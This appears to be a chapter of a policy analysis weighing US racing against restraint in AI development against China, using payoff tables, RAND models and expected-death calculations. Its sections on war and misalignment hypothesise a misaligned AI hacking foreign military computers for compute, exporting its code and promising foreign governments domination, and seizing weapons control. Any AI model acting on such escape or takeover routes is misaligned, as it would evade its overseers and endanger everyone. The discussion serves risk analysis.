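Many advocates of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this view in a payoff table. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is China's.

| | China holds back | China races |
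|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because they think a race is much more dangerous than its advocates admit.

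| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing is still better for the United States whatever China does, since it gets 4 rather than 3 if China holds back and 1 rather than 0 if China races. The United States would prefer to hold back against a racing China only if the payoff for mutual racing fell below 0. Even then, each country would want to race if it expected the other to hold back. Game theorists call that situation a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

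The payoff for mutual racing might well be below 0, because racing could end in human extinction, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say may be much worse than a rival gaining a decisive advantage. But a misaligned Chinese AGI would threaten Americans too, so the risk of extinction also lowers the US payoff for holding back alone.

In the second table, therefore, higher risk makes restraint the better choice only if American restraint also makes Chinese restraint more likely. Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did. With the first table's payoffs, racing is then worth 2 and restraint is worth 3 times the chance that China also holds back, so restraint is better if that chance is above two in three. With the second table's payoffs, that chance need only be above one in three.

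American restraint would be harder to justify if China might hold back even while the United States raced. If the chance of that were 40%, American racing would have an expected payoff of 2.2 in the second table, and American restraint would be better only if it raised the chance of China holding back above 73%. These thresholds are illustrative, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the payoffs to rank the outcomes and advise against giving the exact numbers much weight.

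They offer two reasons to think American policy would influence China. An American race could persuade Chinese leaders that they must race to avoid domination, and that mutual restraint is impossible. If the United States held back, it would also have other ways to stop China from racing, such as offering an agreement or threatening to sabotage Chinese AI projects.

Their final table makes restraint look even better. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead might not bring a decisive advantage, and raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would make AI safer. Each country now prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Katzke and Futerman also see the race to superintelligence as this kind of trust dilemma. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more than one-third likely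 to do so, even if its own choice has no effect on China's. But the payoff of 5 includes the benefits of agreements that the two countries have not yet made.

### When cooperation can hold

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyzes when the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, two identical countries choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. They choose once, at the same time, and agree about the risks and rewards. Exactly one develops AGI and receives a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is *x*, which is less than 50%. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers dangers such as misaligned AGI, misuse and war.

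The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

> (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains on average from the better chance of being first. If that gain is smaller than *c*, neither country wants to accelerate unless the other does, so mutual restraint is stable.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 20%. The gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 80, or 24. If *c* is 10, a country that accelerates alone gains 14 overall, so both are tempted to accelerate. If *c* is 40, it loses 16 overall, and both can safely hold back if each trusts the other to do so. But if China accelerates anyway, the United States loses the 40 whatever it does, and can still gain 24 by accelerating too. Mutual racing is therefore stable however large *c* is. With these payoffs, a country should hold back only if the chance that its rival will do so is above 24/*c*, which is 60% when *c* is 40.

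This result depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one. If the second racer added a cost of more than 24, the United States would do better to hold back even while China raced.

In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. This makes cooperation easier, because a country that cheats gets only one round's head start. If ordinary AI progress is worth the same at either pace, mutual restraint can hold as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below *c*/24. With *c* at 10, the threshold is 42%, although the same value of *c* led to a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once.

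In practice, a round is the time it takes to notice cheating and respond. If AGI had a 60% chance of arriving within a year, cooperation would fail with yearly inspections. It could hold with inspections every three months, because the chance of AGI arriving between visits would be about 20%. Restraint is easier to sustain while AGI is some way off, and frequent inspections matter more as it gets closer.

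The real countries are not identical. The United States has about nine times China's computing power, so it might still have a good chance of being first at a slower pace, and China would gain less by accelerating. Both countries would also have less reason to race if the loser could soon copy the winner's AGI, since *B* would then be close to *A*. A later RAND study by Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that accumulate as AI advances and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

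### Whether China is racing now

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, is a leading critic of the idea that China is racing to AGI. He and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that they saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and its leaders had not made AGI a national priority. Their AI+ Initiative promoted the use of AI throughout the economy. A year later, VandeHei (2026) still found in *Inside China's mind on AI* that Chinese officials were focused on widespread domestic use that they could monitor and steer.

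Spending also suggests that China is not racing to AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, and describes Chinese developers as competing more on efficiency, adoption, and robots and other physical uses of AI. But this is partly because they have little choice. Kyle Chan, who made a similar argument to a House committee in April 2026, listed limited access to computing power and capital among the reasons. It is therefore hard to tell from this evidence whether China does not want to race to AGI or lacks the means.

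The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) interprets the same policies differently. The state builds computing centres and funds research, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products, so a policy of spreading AI through the economy can also be a way to pursue AGI. The article cites a statement by the head of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, as evidence that the Party now considers general intelligence attainable and necessary. The statement is stronger evidence of Alibaba's aims than of the government's.

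China's new Five-Year Plan may be better evidence. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that such plans commit state resources and usually affect whether provincial leaders are promoted. But people disagree about whether the plan refers to AGI or only to "general-purpose" AI, which could be much less capable than the best humans.

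Chinese companies have become more openly ambitious since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote. According to a 2026 article in The Wire China, the strong Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 surprised people who had inferred from Beijing's interest in practical uses that Chinese laboratories were not working at the frontier. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Chinese developers were trying to catch up in self-improving AI. By November, the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. His impression is that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

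On this evidence, China's government does not appear to be racing, but several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI and the state is helping them. The situation in the United States is similar, except that American companies have far more money and chips.

### Safety statements and the American race story

China's government has also said a good deal about AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mention a planned AI law, a 2024 Party resolution that proposed an oversight system, and the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts launched in Paris in February 2025 with government support. In November 2026, the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language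 on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The journal did not call for slower development, and some readers thought the warning expressed only the journal's own view.

These statements are encouraging, but China has reason to sound cooperative whether or not it intends to slow down, because it would benefit from an American slowdown either way. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, asks whether the leading powers can compete and cooperate without seeking domination. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) observes that Beijing is also trying to set the rules for AI as its own models catch up.

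Ó hÉigeartaigh denies that China is racing, and also says that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and world dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this passage, add that some of these people probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes how technology companies have spread the story through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. American AI companies have an interest in the story because it gives them an argument against regulation and for public support.

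This is a reason to distrust what the companies say about China, but they could still be right, and Chinese secrecy would make a race hard for outsiders to see. But their account of China could also become true because Americans believe it. Paul Triolo, in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy and argues that American export controls obstruct a global safety regime that would include China.

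### How China might react to an American slowdown

China's present conduct is only indirect evidence of what it would do if the United States held back, since American companies have not held back. If China has not started a crash programme despite years of American talk about a race, it may have little interest in one. But this would also weaken the claim that American racing provokes China to race, since American policy would not yet have had that effect. Critics who make that claim could answer that Washington has not raced consistently or that Chinese leaders only recently began to take AGI seriously.

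China might also be holding back because it doubts that it could win, in which case it might speed up if the United States stopped. Chinese laboratories have too few chips to do so easily, and any that rely on distilling American models would slow down when American laboratories did. These limits may not last, because China is working hard to make its own chips and a laboratory that can automate its own research has less need to copy others.

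Export controls could make it harder for China to sprint toward AGI, but if Triolo is right, they also make China less willing to cooperate. If the United States slowed down while tightening controls, Chinese leaders might see an attempt to preserve the American lead without giving up much, and they would have little reason to reciprocate.

The evidence does not justify much confidence in any of the four patterns of behaviour. One might roughly estimate a 30% chance that China would race whatever the United States did, 30% that it would race only if the United States raced, 20% that it would not race in either case, and 20% that it would race only if the United States held back. China would then have a 60% chance of racing if the United States raced and a 50% chance if the United States slowed down unconditionally. American restraint would make Chinese restraint only ten percentage points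 more likely, well short of the 33 points needed in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's second table.

### Unilateral, conditional and verified restraint

Unilateral restraint means the United States slows down regardless of what China does. This policy can begin at once and needs nobody's consent, but China loses nothing by taking advantage of it. Conditional restraint means the United States slows down only as long as China does not race. A verified agreement means both countries accept limits and allow inspectors to check compliance.

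The table applies the four chances just given to the invented risks at the start of this section. It assumes that the threat of an American response would deter China if it hoped to race alone. If China raced anyway, the United States would resume racing, but the delay would raise the chance of Chinese dominance from 3% to 4%. The table also assumes a 10% chance that China would break a verified agreement, with the same consequences.

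| US policy | Chance that China races | War | Misalignment catastrophe | Chinese dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 60% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Unilateral restraint | 50% | 6.5% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Conditional restraint | 30% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Verified agreement | 10% | 6.3% | 4.5% | 1.3% |

Racing adds about two points each to the risks of war and misalignment compared with unilateral restraint, but lowers the risk of Chinese dominance by 1.5 points. Compared with conditional restraint, it adds almost as much risk of war and just as much risk of misalignment, without lowering the risk of Chinese dominance. An advocate of racing who argues only against unilateral restraint therefore fails to address the stronger alternative.

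Conditional restraint works this well only if the United States notices a Chinese race in time and can respond. It would need good intelligence about Chinese laboratories and enough chips and researchers ready to speed up again. If it noticed only after China had built a long lead, the result would be closer to that of unilateral restraint. A false alarm could also restart the race. As with preventive war, China would have to be able to see the American slowdown.

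A verified agreement would reduce the danger of such mistakes, but the two countries are far from having one. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but neither government gave much detail. Inspectors checking for violations might learn commercial or military secrets, so both countries would have reason to limit their access. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the penalties for cheating would have to be very strong, and mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

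The large data centres that train today's leading models are relatively easy to monitor, but as algorithms improve, developers will need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. Rendall and colleagues expect that superintelligence will eventually be possible on widely available hardware. Inspectors who monitored only large data centres would then miss it.

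## When racing brings both war and unsafe AGI

The comparison of racing with restraint has so far added the harm from war to the harm from misaligned AGI as if neither affected the other. Critics of racing often say the two risks are correlated and suggest that this makes racing worse than separate estimates imply. Whether it does depends on what they mean by "correlated".

### Three meanings of correlation

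The claim that racing brings both war and unsafe AGI might mean only that racing makes each more likely. The working estimates of one or two percentage points each already include this, so it is no further reason against racing.

They might mean that one disaster causes the other. For example, a war could lead an army to give an AI control of its weapons before anyone had tested it properly. Or they might mean that both disasters are most likely in the same possible futures. If AI improves very suddenly, China will have more to fear from an American lead, and laboratories will have less time to make their systems safe. Both dangers will then be greater, even if neither causes the other.

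Suppose each disaster has a 10% chance of happening.

| | Both happen | Exactly one happens | Neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| Perfectly correlated | 10% | 0% | 90% |

If a war and an AGI disaster each have a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 19% if they are independent and 10% if they always happen together. So if the separate probabilities stay the same, positive correlation makes it more likely that both disasters happen, but also more likely that neither does.

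If the losses simply add up, expected harm is the same whether the two disasters are independent or perfectly correlated. With the invented losses used earlier, 5 million life-equivalents for a war and 30 million for a misalignment catastrophe, it is 3.5 million either way. Correlation changes this only if one disaster affects how much harm the other does. If everyone the war killed would otherwise have died in the AI catastrophe, the combined loss would be 30 million, and expected harm would be 3.45 million with independence and 3 million with perfect correlation. But a war might also leave governments too weak to contain the AI. If that raised the combined loss to 50 million, expected harm would be 3.65 million with independence and 5 million with perfect correlation.

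Any real correlation between the two disasters is probably far from perfect. For example, sudden and gradual AI progress might be equally likely, with each disaster having an 18% chance if progress is sudden and a 2% chance if it is gradual. Each disaster then has a 10% chance overall. The chance of both happening is only 1.6%, close to the 1% for independent risks, even though each disaster is nine times as likely under sudden progress. The correlation matters more to someone who learns which kind of progress is coming, because news of a sudden acceleration in AI should raise both estimates from 10% to 18%.

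### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the belief motivating an American race also makes the race dangerous, and they call this the "Manhattan Trap". They adopt two assumptions from advocates of racing without defending either. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

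On these assumptions, an American project would give China the motive for preventive war described earlier. A full nuclear war would be as bad for China as the project itself. But Chinese leaders might hope to keep an attack limited, using cyberweapons, conventional missiles or perhaps a few small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories.

The assumption of a decisive advantage also bears on misalignment. If AI improved gradually, other countries could copy each step or intervene in time, so nobody would get far enough ahead to dominate. A decisive advantage therefore probably requires a sudden leap. But methods of control that worked on one system might fail on a vastly more capable one, and after a sudden leap developers would have little time to invent new ones. The RAND study of preventive attack is consistent with the view that futures with such leaps are the worst. It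 finds war unlikely overall but, in a passage Clark quotes, puts the odds of attack highest if leaders expect AGI to bring decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways out of the trap:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
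- The United States might hide its progress. But a project of this size would need huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers, all of which China could watch.
- China might expect to win. But then the race would be very close, and the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

If China can steal American research, it can keep up and the race achieves little. If it cannot, China has more reason to use force. Tight security would also tend to concentrate the project in a few places, making it easier to destroy.

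The argument shows that China would have a motive to attack, but a government with a motive for war can still decide against it. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never attacked, even though China at first had no bomb to retaliate with. China would now be considering an attack on a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

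For an attack to make sense to Chinese leaders, they would have to believe that

> chance of domination if China waits × chance that an attack prevents it × badness of domination > badness of the war

If the target is Taiwan's chip factories, the first two numbers will tend to move in opposite directions as AGI approaches, as these invented values illustrate.

| Time until American AGI | Chance of domination if China waits | Chance that wrecking the factories prevents it | How many times worse than war domination must be |
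|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 60% | About 8 |
| 2 years | 50% | 30% | About 7 |
| 6 months | 90% | 5% | About 22 |

On these numbers, an attack on Taiwan looks attractive only if Chinese leaders think domination is several times worse than a war with the United States. Some might, and they might also find a war more acceptable because it could win them Taiwan, which they want anyway. But the motive for attacking Taiwan over AI does not just keep growing until someone acts on it. In the last months before AGI, a frightened government would have to consider striking the American data centres themselves, with a much greater risk of nuclear retaliation.

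A country could also interfere with its rival in milder ways, such as sabotage. Root begins his game-theoretic study with a single-round model in which both countries would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. That is gloomier than the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe. Sabotage seems more likely than war as a response to a race, but it could still do harm if it damaged the systems laboratories use to monitor their AI.

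The trap argument also applies only to some advocates of a race. It is strongest against those who, like Aschenbrenner, justify racing by the prospect of total military superiority. Someone who wants the United States to lead in AI to help its economy, or to make its conventional forces somewhat stronger, need not believe that AI will bring a decisive advantage.

### When the two governments believe different things

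In their answer to the first way out, Katzke and Futerman assume that the United States would race only against a China that was already racing. But the US government might believe in superintelligence while the Chinese government doubted it, and race anyway because it feared that the Chinese government would change its mind later or that a Chinese company would succeed without much state help. China would then have little reason to attack, at least at first.

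Powers-Riggs and Bresnick suggest that Beijing may be betting that the excitement about AGI is overblown, but that American progress, export controls and rhetoric could force it to reconsider. If Chinese leaders took AGI seriously only at the last moment, they would have less time to catch up or negotiate. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A policy that relied on China's doubts about AGI might therefore be safe for years and then become dangerous within weeks.

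Conversely, Beijing might believe in a decisive advantage while Washington did not. China might then fear American companies even though the US government was not racing. Even a mistaken fear could lead to war, and Patell and Guest add that it might also make the frightened country more reckless in its own AI development.

However, belief in powerful AI does not always make a government less careful. A government that takes superintelligence seriously might do more both to counter its rival and to prevent misalignment, while a sceptical government would probably neglect both. Stronger belief in powerful AI could therefore raise the risk of war while lowering the risk of misalignment.

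Much depends on whether leaders believe there is an advantage to being first. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on how the US government should respond to the emergence of an AGI. Participants who thought the first mover in AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. That belief could plausibly increase the risks of both war and carelessness. Believing that AI is powerful and hard to control might reduce both.

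### How a war could make AGI less safe

In wartime the US government would probably want the best AI models for its own forces, and might take control of the companies that make them. Researchers who now study whether models deceive their users might have to work on drones and cyberattacks instead. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to investigate accidents the way METR did at OpenAI in 2026.

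Generals might give AI more control over weapons, perhaps even nuclear ones, because people could not react fast enough. Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions, but a country losing a war might be tempted to automate them, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for launching a retaliatory strike. If an AI given control of weapons were misaligned, it would have power that it would otherwise have to seize.

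A war would also make it very hard for the two countries to work together on safety. The dialogue and incident channel they agreed to in September 2026 might collapse within the first week of fighting, even though they would be most useful during a war, when each government might mistake a runaway AI for an enemy attack.

The United States could also lose the lead it might otherwise use to proceed cautiously. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, a leading American company discovers that its most advanced AI is misaligned. In one ending, the United States combines the computing power of its leading companies and uses its lead over China to slow down and build a safer system. In the other, it keeps racing and humanity loses control. Chinese leaders in the scenario consider moving against Taiwan because the United States has so much more computing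 power, but no war breaks out.

A war over Taiwan would shrink the American lead in computing power, but the lead would probably outlast a short war. Some suggest that the United States and China might end up roughly equal, so that neither could pause without falling behind when it found a misaligned system. This is possible, but it would take some time. Suppose the United States starts with nine units of computing power and China with one, and that each can add only one unit a year without Taiwan. After two years the ratio would be 11 to 3, still nearly four to one. China also relies on Taiwanese chips, some of them in data centres abroad, and would lose access to new ones.

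A war over Taiwan could have these effects even if it had nothing to do with AI. An 8% chance of a US–China war before 2030 is roughly 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of a war before AGI would be about 4% if AGI were two years away and 17% if it were nine years away. Someone who expects AGI to take longer should give more weight to the possibility that war will change how it arrives.

### How long a war would delay AGI

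A war could make AGI safer if it delayed AGI and people used the time well. It might also disrupt factories outside Taiwan. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) points out that two of the three main makers of memory chips, which AI processors need, have factories in South Korea. If the fighting closed Korean ports as well, the Arizona plants could run short of memory.

A long blockade might stop production even if nobody damaged a factory. TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024. In the CSIS blockade games, power supply could fall to 24% of normal, and TSMC would then need a third of what was left. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that Taiwan would ration other businesses before its chipmakers in a gas shortage, but hospitals and water pumps would need power too. Finished chips would also still have to get past the blockade.

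Published guesses about how long the rest of the industry would need to replace TSMC range from under two years to more than a decade. But the delay to AGI could be much shorter than the disruption to chip supply, because existing data centres would keep running and researchers would keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware.

An example gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips is 100 when the war begins. Each year in peacetime, the stock doubles and better software doubles what each chip can do, so effective computing power quadruples. The war cuts the supply of new chips to 10 a year for two years. Factories elsewhere then supply 50 in the third year and 100 in the fourth, after which the stock doubles every year again.

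| Time until AGI without a war | Delay if software improves as before | Delay if software improvement slows |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 months | 11 months |
| 1 year | 9 months | 18 months |
| 2 years | 14 months | 25 months |
| 4 years | 15 months | 25 months |

An AGI one year away, for instance, would need effective computing power of 400. After a year of war, the stock of chips is 110 and each chip does twice as much, giving 220. Effective computing power reaches 480 after two years and passes 400 at about 21 months, so AGI arrives nine months late. The last column assumes that software improves by only 50% a year until the chip supply recovers, because researchers have fewer chips for experiments.

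A delay of one or two years therefore seems a reasonable estimate for a war that destroys the factories while AGI is still some way off. The delay would be longer if the factories took a decade to replace, and shorter if a blockade ended after a few months with the factories intact.

The government could cancel much of the delay by pooling the chips that companies already have. If four equal companies had been competing, a single project with all their chips would have four times the computing power of any one of them. In this example that equals a year's progress, so the project could immediately build an AGI that would otherwise have been a year away. Real projects could not combine so smoothly, but a war late in the race might still bring AGI sooner. Traders seem to think this unlikely. In a small play-money market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, they put the chance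 that military research would outweigh the loss of chips at 18%.

Extra time would improve safety only if someone used it for safety work. A laboratory short of chips in peacetime might study its existing models more closely, but in wartime it may have to give most of its chips to the army. A shortage could also encourage researchers to look for much more efficient algorithms, which would allow faster progress when the supply recovered and make limits on computing power harder to enforce.

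### How misaligned AI could start a war

An AI pursuing its own goals might break into foreign military computers to get more computing power. The country that owned them would see an attack coming from American data centres and might not believe Washington's explanation that nobody had ordered it. Rendall and colleagues also warn that secret cyberattacks could compromise a government's forces without its knowledge, so that both sides entered a crisis expecting to win.

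Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a misaligned AI could seek help abroad by sending its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments and promising to help them dominate the world. The country where the AI originated would then have a strong reason to attack any government that accepted. Any government that believed a rival was losing control of a superintelligence might also want to destroy the rival's data centres before it was too late, even if it had never feared the rival itself.

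A smaller accident could have the opposite effect. If a misaligned system did serious but limited damage in both countries, their governments might agree to limits they had rejected when the danger was hypothetical. A complete AI takeover would also rule out a later war between the two governments, but that would do little to offset the harm of the takeover.

### How much these connections matter

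The effect of war on AI safety matters little to the choice between racing and restraint. Suppose the risk of a misalignment catastrophe is 5% without a US–China war and 7% after one. If racing adds two percentage points to the chance of war, that added chance raises the risk of misalignment by 2% of two points, or 0.04 points. The direct effect of racing on that risk was one or two points, at least 25 times as large. Even if a war doubled the risk to 10%, the increase through war would be only 0.1 points. The effects of racing on war and on misalignment can therefore be estimated separately without much error.

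How bad a war would be depends heavily on whether it makes a misalignment catastrophe more or less likely. If such a catastrophe killed all 8.2 billion people, a war that raised its probability by two points would cause 164 million additional expected deaths, over 30 times the 5 million life-equivalents assumed for the war itself. A war that lowered the probability by two points would prevent the same number. Someone who was certain that the delay caused by a war over Taiwan would make AGI safer might therefore conclude that the war would be good.

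That conclusion would require much more confidence than the evidence allows. Nobody knows whether the extra time would improve safety more than military control of AI and the end of cooperation would harm it, and a late war might not delay AGI at all. An agreement to limit the production of AI chips could provide the same delay without killing anyone or giving either army a reason to take over the laboratories.

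## Which estimates decide the verdict

We now have rough estimates for every term in the comparison of racing with restraint, so we can calculate a result and see which terms matter most. The numbers below are illustrative and count only people alive today. For most of these numbers, the added probability of war affects the result much less than whether racing increases the risk of misaligned AGI.

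### A worked example

Suppose racing adds two percentage points to the probability of a US–China war. Suppose also that the war would kill 200,000 people and have a 5% chance of becoming a strategic nuclear exchange that kills 100 million more. The 5% is higher than the 2% assumed earlier, which favours critics who worry about war. Expected deaths in a war are then 200,000 plus 5% of 100 million, or 5.2 million. Racing adds 2% of that, or 104,000 expected deaths.

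If racing also adds one percentage point to the probability that misaligned AGI kills everyone, it adds 82 million expected deaths, given the 8.2 billion people alive. That is almost 800 times as many as racing adds through war.

In return, racing cuts the probability of Chinese dominance by ten points. This is generous to racing, since the cut in the earlier middle view was only 1.6 points. The break-even value for the loss from Chinese dominance is

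> (104,000 + 82,000,000) / 0.10 ≈ 821 million life-equivalents

Racing is the better policy only if Chinese dominance would be worse than 821 million deaths. If racing added no misalignment risk, that threshold would be only about 1 million deaths.

The loss reaches 821 million only if the 6.8 billion people outside China would accept, on average, a 12% risk of death to avoid Chinese rule. The earlier range for that risk was 1% to 10%, so restraint is the better choice, though not by much at 10%. At the lower break-even value, the risk is about 1 in 6,500, which many people would surely accept.

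### Changing the estimates

| Change to the example | Break-even loss from Chinese dominance |
|---|---|
| None | 821 million |
| Racing adds 5 points to the chance of war, not 2 | 823 million |
| 20% of wars become a strategic exchange, not 5% | 824 million |
| A strategic exchange kills 2 billion, mostly through famine | 840 million |
| Racing adds 0.1 points to the risk of extinction, not 1 | 83 million |
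| Racing adds 3 points to the risk of extinction | 2.5 billion |
| Misaligned AGI kills 100 million people, not everyone | 11 million |
| Racing cuts the chance of Chinese dominance by 3 points, not 10 | 2.7 billion |

None of the changes to the war estimates moves the break-even value by more than 3%. Even if racing raised the probability of war from 0 to 100%, it would add only 5.2 million expected deaths, a sixteenth of the number from misalignment. In the famine case, racing would have to raise the probability of war by 82 percentage points to do as much harm as raising extinction risk by one. Including lost output doesn't change this either, since at $10 million per life it raises the harm that racing does through war from 104,000 to 126,000 life-equivalents.

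The severity of an AI catastrophe matters much more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people. If misaligned AGI killed exactly that many, each added percentage point of risk would mean 1 million expected deaths, rather than the 82 million expected if it killed everyone. Critics of racing often quote probabilities of "catastrophe" from surveys with even lower thresholds, and they can't multiply those probabilities by the world's population.

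The next table changes two estimates together. Each cell gives the break-even loss from Chinese dominance.

| Extinction risk added by racing | Dominance cut by 1 point | Dominance cut by 3 points | Dominance cut by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 3 million | 1 million |
| None, with famine | 200 million | 67 million | 20 million |
| 0.1 points | 830 million | 277 million | 83 million |
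| 1 point | 8.2 billion | 2.7 billion | 821 million |
| 3 points | 25 billion | 8.2 billion | 2.5 billion |

When the break-even value is above 8.2 billion, racing is the better policy only if living under Chinese dominance would be worse than death.

### A simple rule

When the harm from war is comparatively small, we can leave it out. Racing is then better if the cut in the probability of dominance times the badness of dominance exceeds the added probability of extinction times the badness of extinction. Rearranging gives

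> added probability of extinction / reduction in probability of dominance < badness of dominance / badness of extinction

In the worked example, the left side is 1/10, so racing is better if dominance is more than a tenth as bad as extinction. The example from Katzke and Futerman, with a threshold of 8/18, follows the same rule. The rule applies only if racing makes extinction more likely and dominance less likely, since otherwise there is no trade-off.

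The left side is a ratio, so a mild policy can pass or fail as easily as a drastic one. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race with China by perhaps 1–2%. Suppose meeting those demands raised the chance of Chinese dominance by 0.2 percentage points and lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Rejecting the demands would then be right only if Chinese dominance were more than half as bad as extinction.

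*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives another break-even value, the odds of winning at which a country would want to break an AI agreement and race. It assumes that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and that a race has at least a 10% chance of ending in doom, so the country would need odds of about 3 to 1. We can reproduce this figure by valuing the agreement at 1 and both defeat and doom at 0. Racing is then worth 0.9 × 1.5 × the chance of winning, which exceeds 1 only if that chance is above 74%. If winning were worth ten times as much as the agreement, a chance of about 11% would be enough. Here too, the answer depends heavily on how much better one political outcome is than another.

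A country might race even when this kind of calculation weighs against racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players who race to AGI although each expects a net loss after counting the harm from misalignment, because leading is still better than following.

### Deaths that earlier AGI might prevent

The formula leaves out the benefits of getting AGI sooner, which could be large enough to change the verdict. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also considers only people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

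At that rate, 62 million people die each year. If an AI could prevent all these deaths and racing brought it a year sooner, the lives saved would offset three quarters of the 82 million expected deaths from misalignment. The break-even loss from Chinese dominance would then fall from 821 million to about 200 million. If racing brought the AI 16 months sooner, racing would be the better policy even if Chinese dominance did no harm. Delaying the AI by a year would save lives overall only if the delay cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.76 percentage points.

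These figures should be discounted for the chance that AGI fails to produce the cures, or that governments and companies deliver them slowly. All deaths also count equally in these figures. Without rejuvenation, many of the people saved would be old and gain only a few years, whereas the average person would lose about 40 years of life if humanity went extinct.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people would live another 1,400 years on average if it went well and 40 years without it. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds even at a 96% risk of killing everyone. Restraint, however, might delay AGI by only a year or two. His models that allow for delay often favour moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though a race could make that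 pause difficult.

### Three sets of beliefs

A person's estimates for war, misalignment and dominance should be consistent with each other, because all three depend on what that person thinks AI can do. The table gives consistent estimates from three imaginary people. All three accept that a war would cause 5.2 million expected deaths, and none counts the benefits of earlier AGI.

| | Race advocate | Misalignment pessimist | AI sceptic |
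|---|---|---|---|
| Added probability of war | 3 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| Added probability of extinction | 0.2 points | 35 points | 0 |
| Cut in probability of Chinese dominance | 10 points | 3 points | 0.1 points |
| Loss from Chinese dominance | 680 million | 680 million | 68 million |
| Harm added through war | 0.16 million | 0.16 million | 0.10 million |
| Harm added through misalignment | 16 million | 2,870 million | 0 |
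| Harm averted by reducing Chinese dominance | 68 million | 20 million | 0.07 million |
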